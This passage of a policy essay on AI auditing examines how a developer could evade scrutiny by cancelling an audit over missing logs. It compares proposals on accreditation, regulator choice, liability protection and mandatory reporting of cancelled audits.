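Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, and to state in their reports what they could not see. But a developer that cancels the contract early may prevent any report, unless the contract lets the auditor report on an unfinished audit. The accreditation body that Brundage and colleagues propose could punish a bad auditor but could not make the developer resume the audit.

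Auditors at levels 1 and 2 also assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them. A sudden cancellation over missing logs is a reason to doubt this, so the next audit should be at a higher level. The developer has no reason to agree to that unless a customer, an insurer or the law requires it.

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the developer must have a regulator, but it might hire another, which may never hear about the logs. Under Fathom's plan, a developer that left would also lose its partial protection from lawsuits unless another verifier certified it. The risk of losing that protection might persuade it to stay if the logs contained something minor, but it would leave if they revealed a failure that would cost more than the protection was worth.

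A law could close much of this gap cheaply by requiring the developer and the auditor to report a cancelled audit to an authority within a few days, with the reasons, and requiring the developer to keep its records. The authority would not need enough staff to audit every developer, because it could look first at those whose audits were cancelled. But where audits are voluntary, this rule would lead some developers to refuse to start one, or to agree only to a scope that was unlikely to lead to the missing logs.
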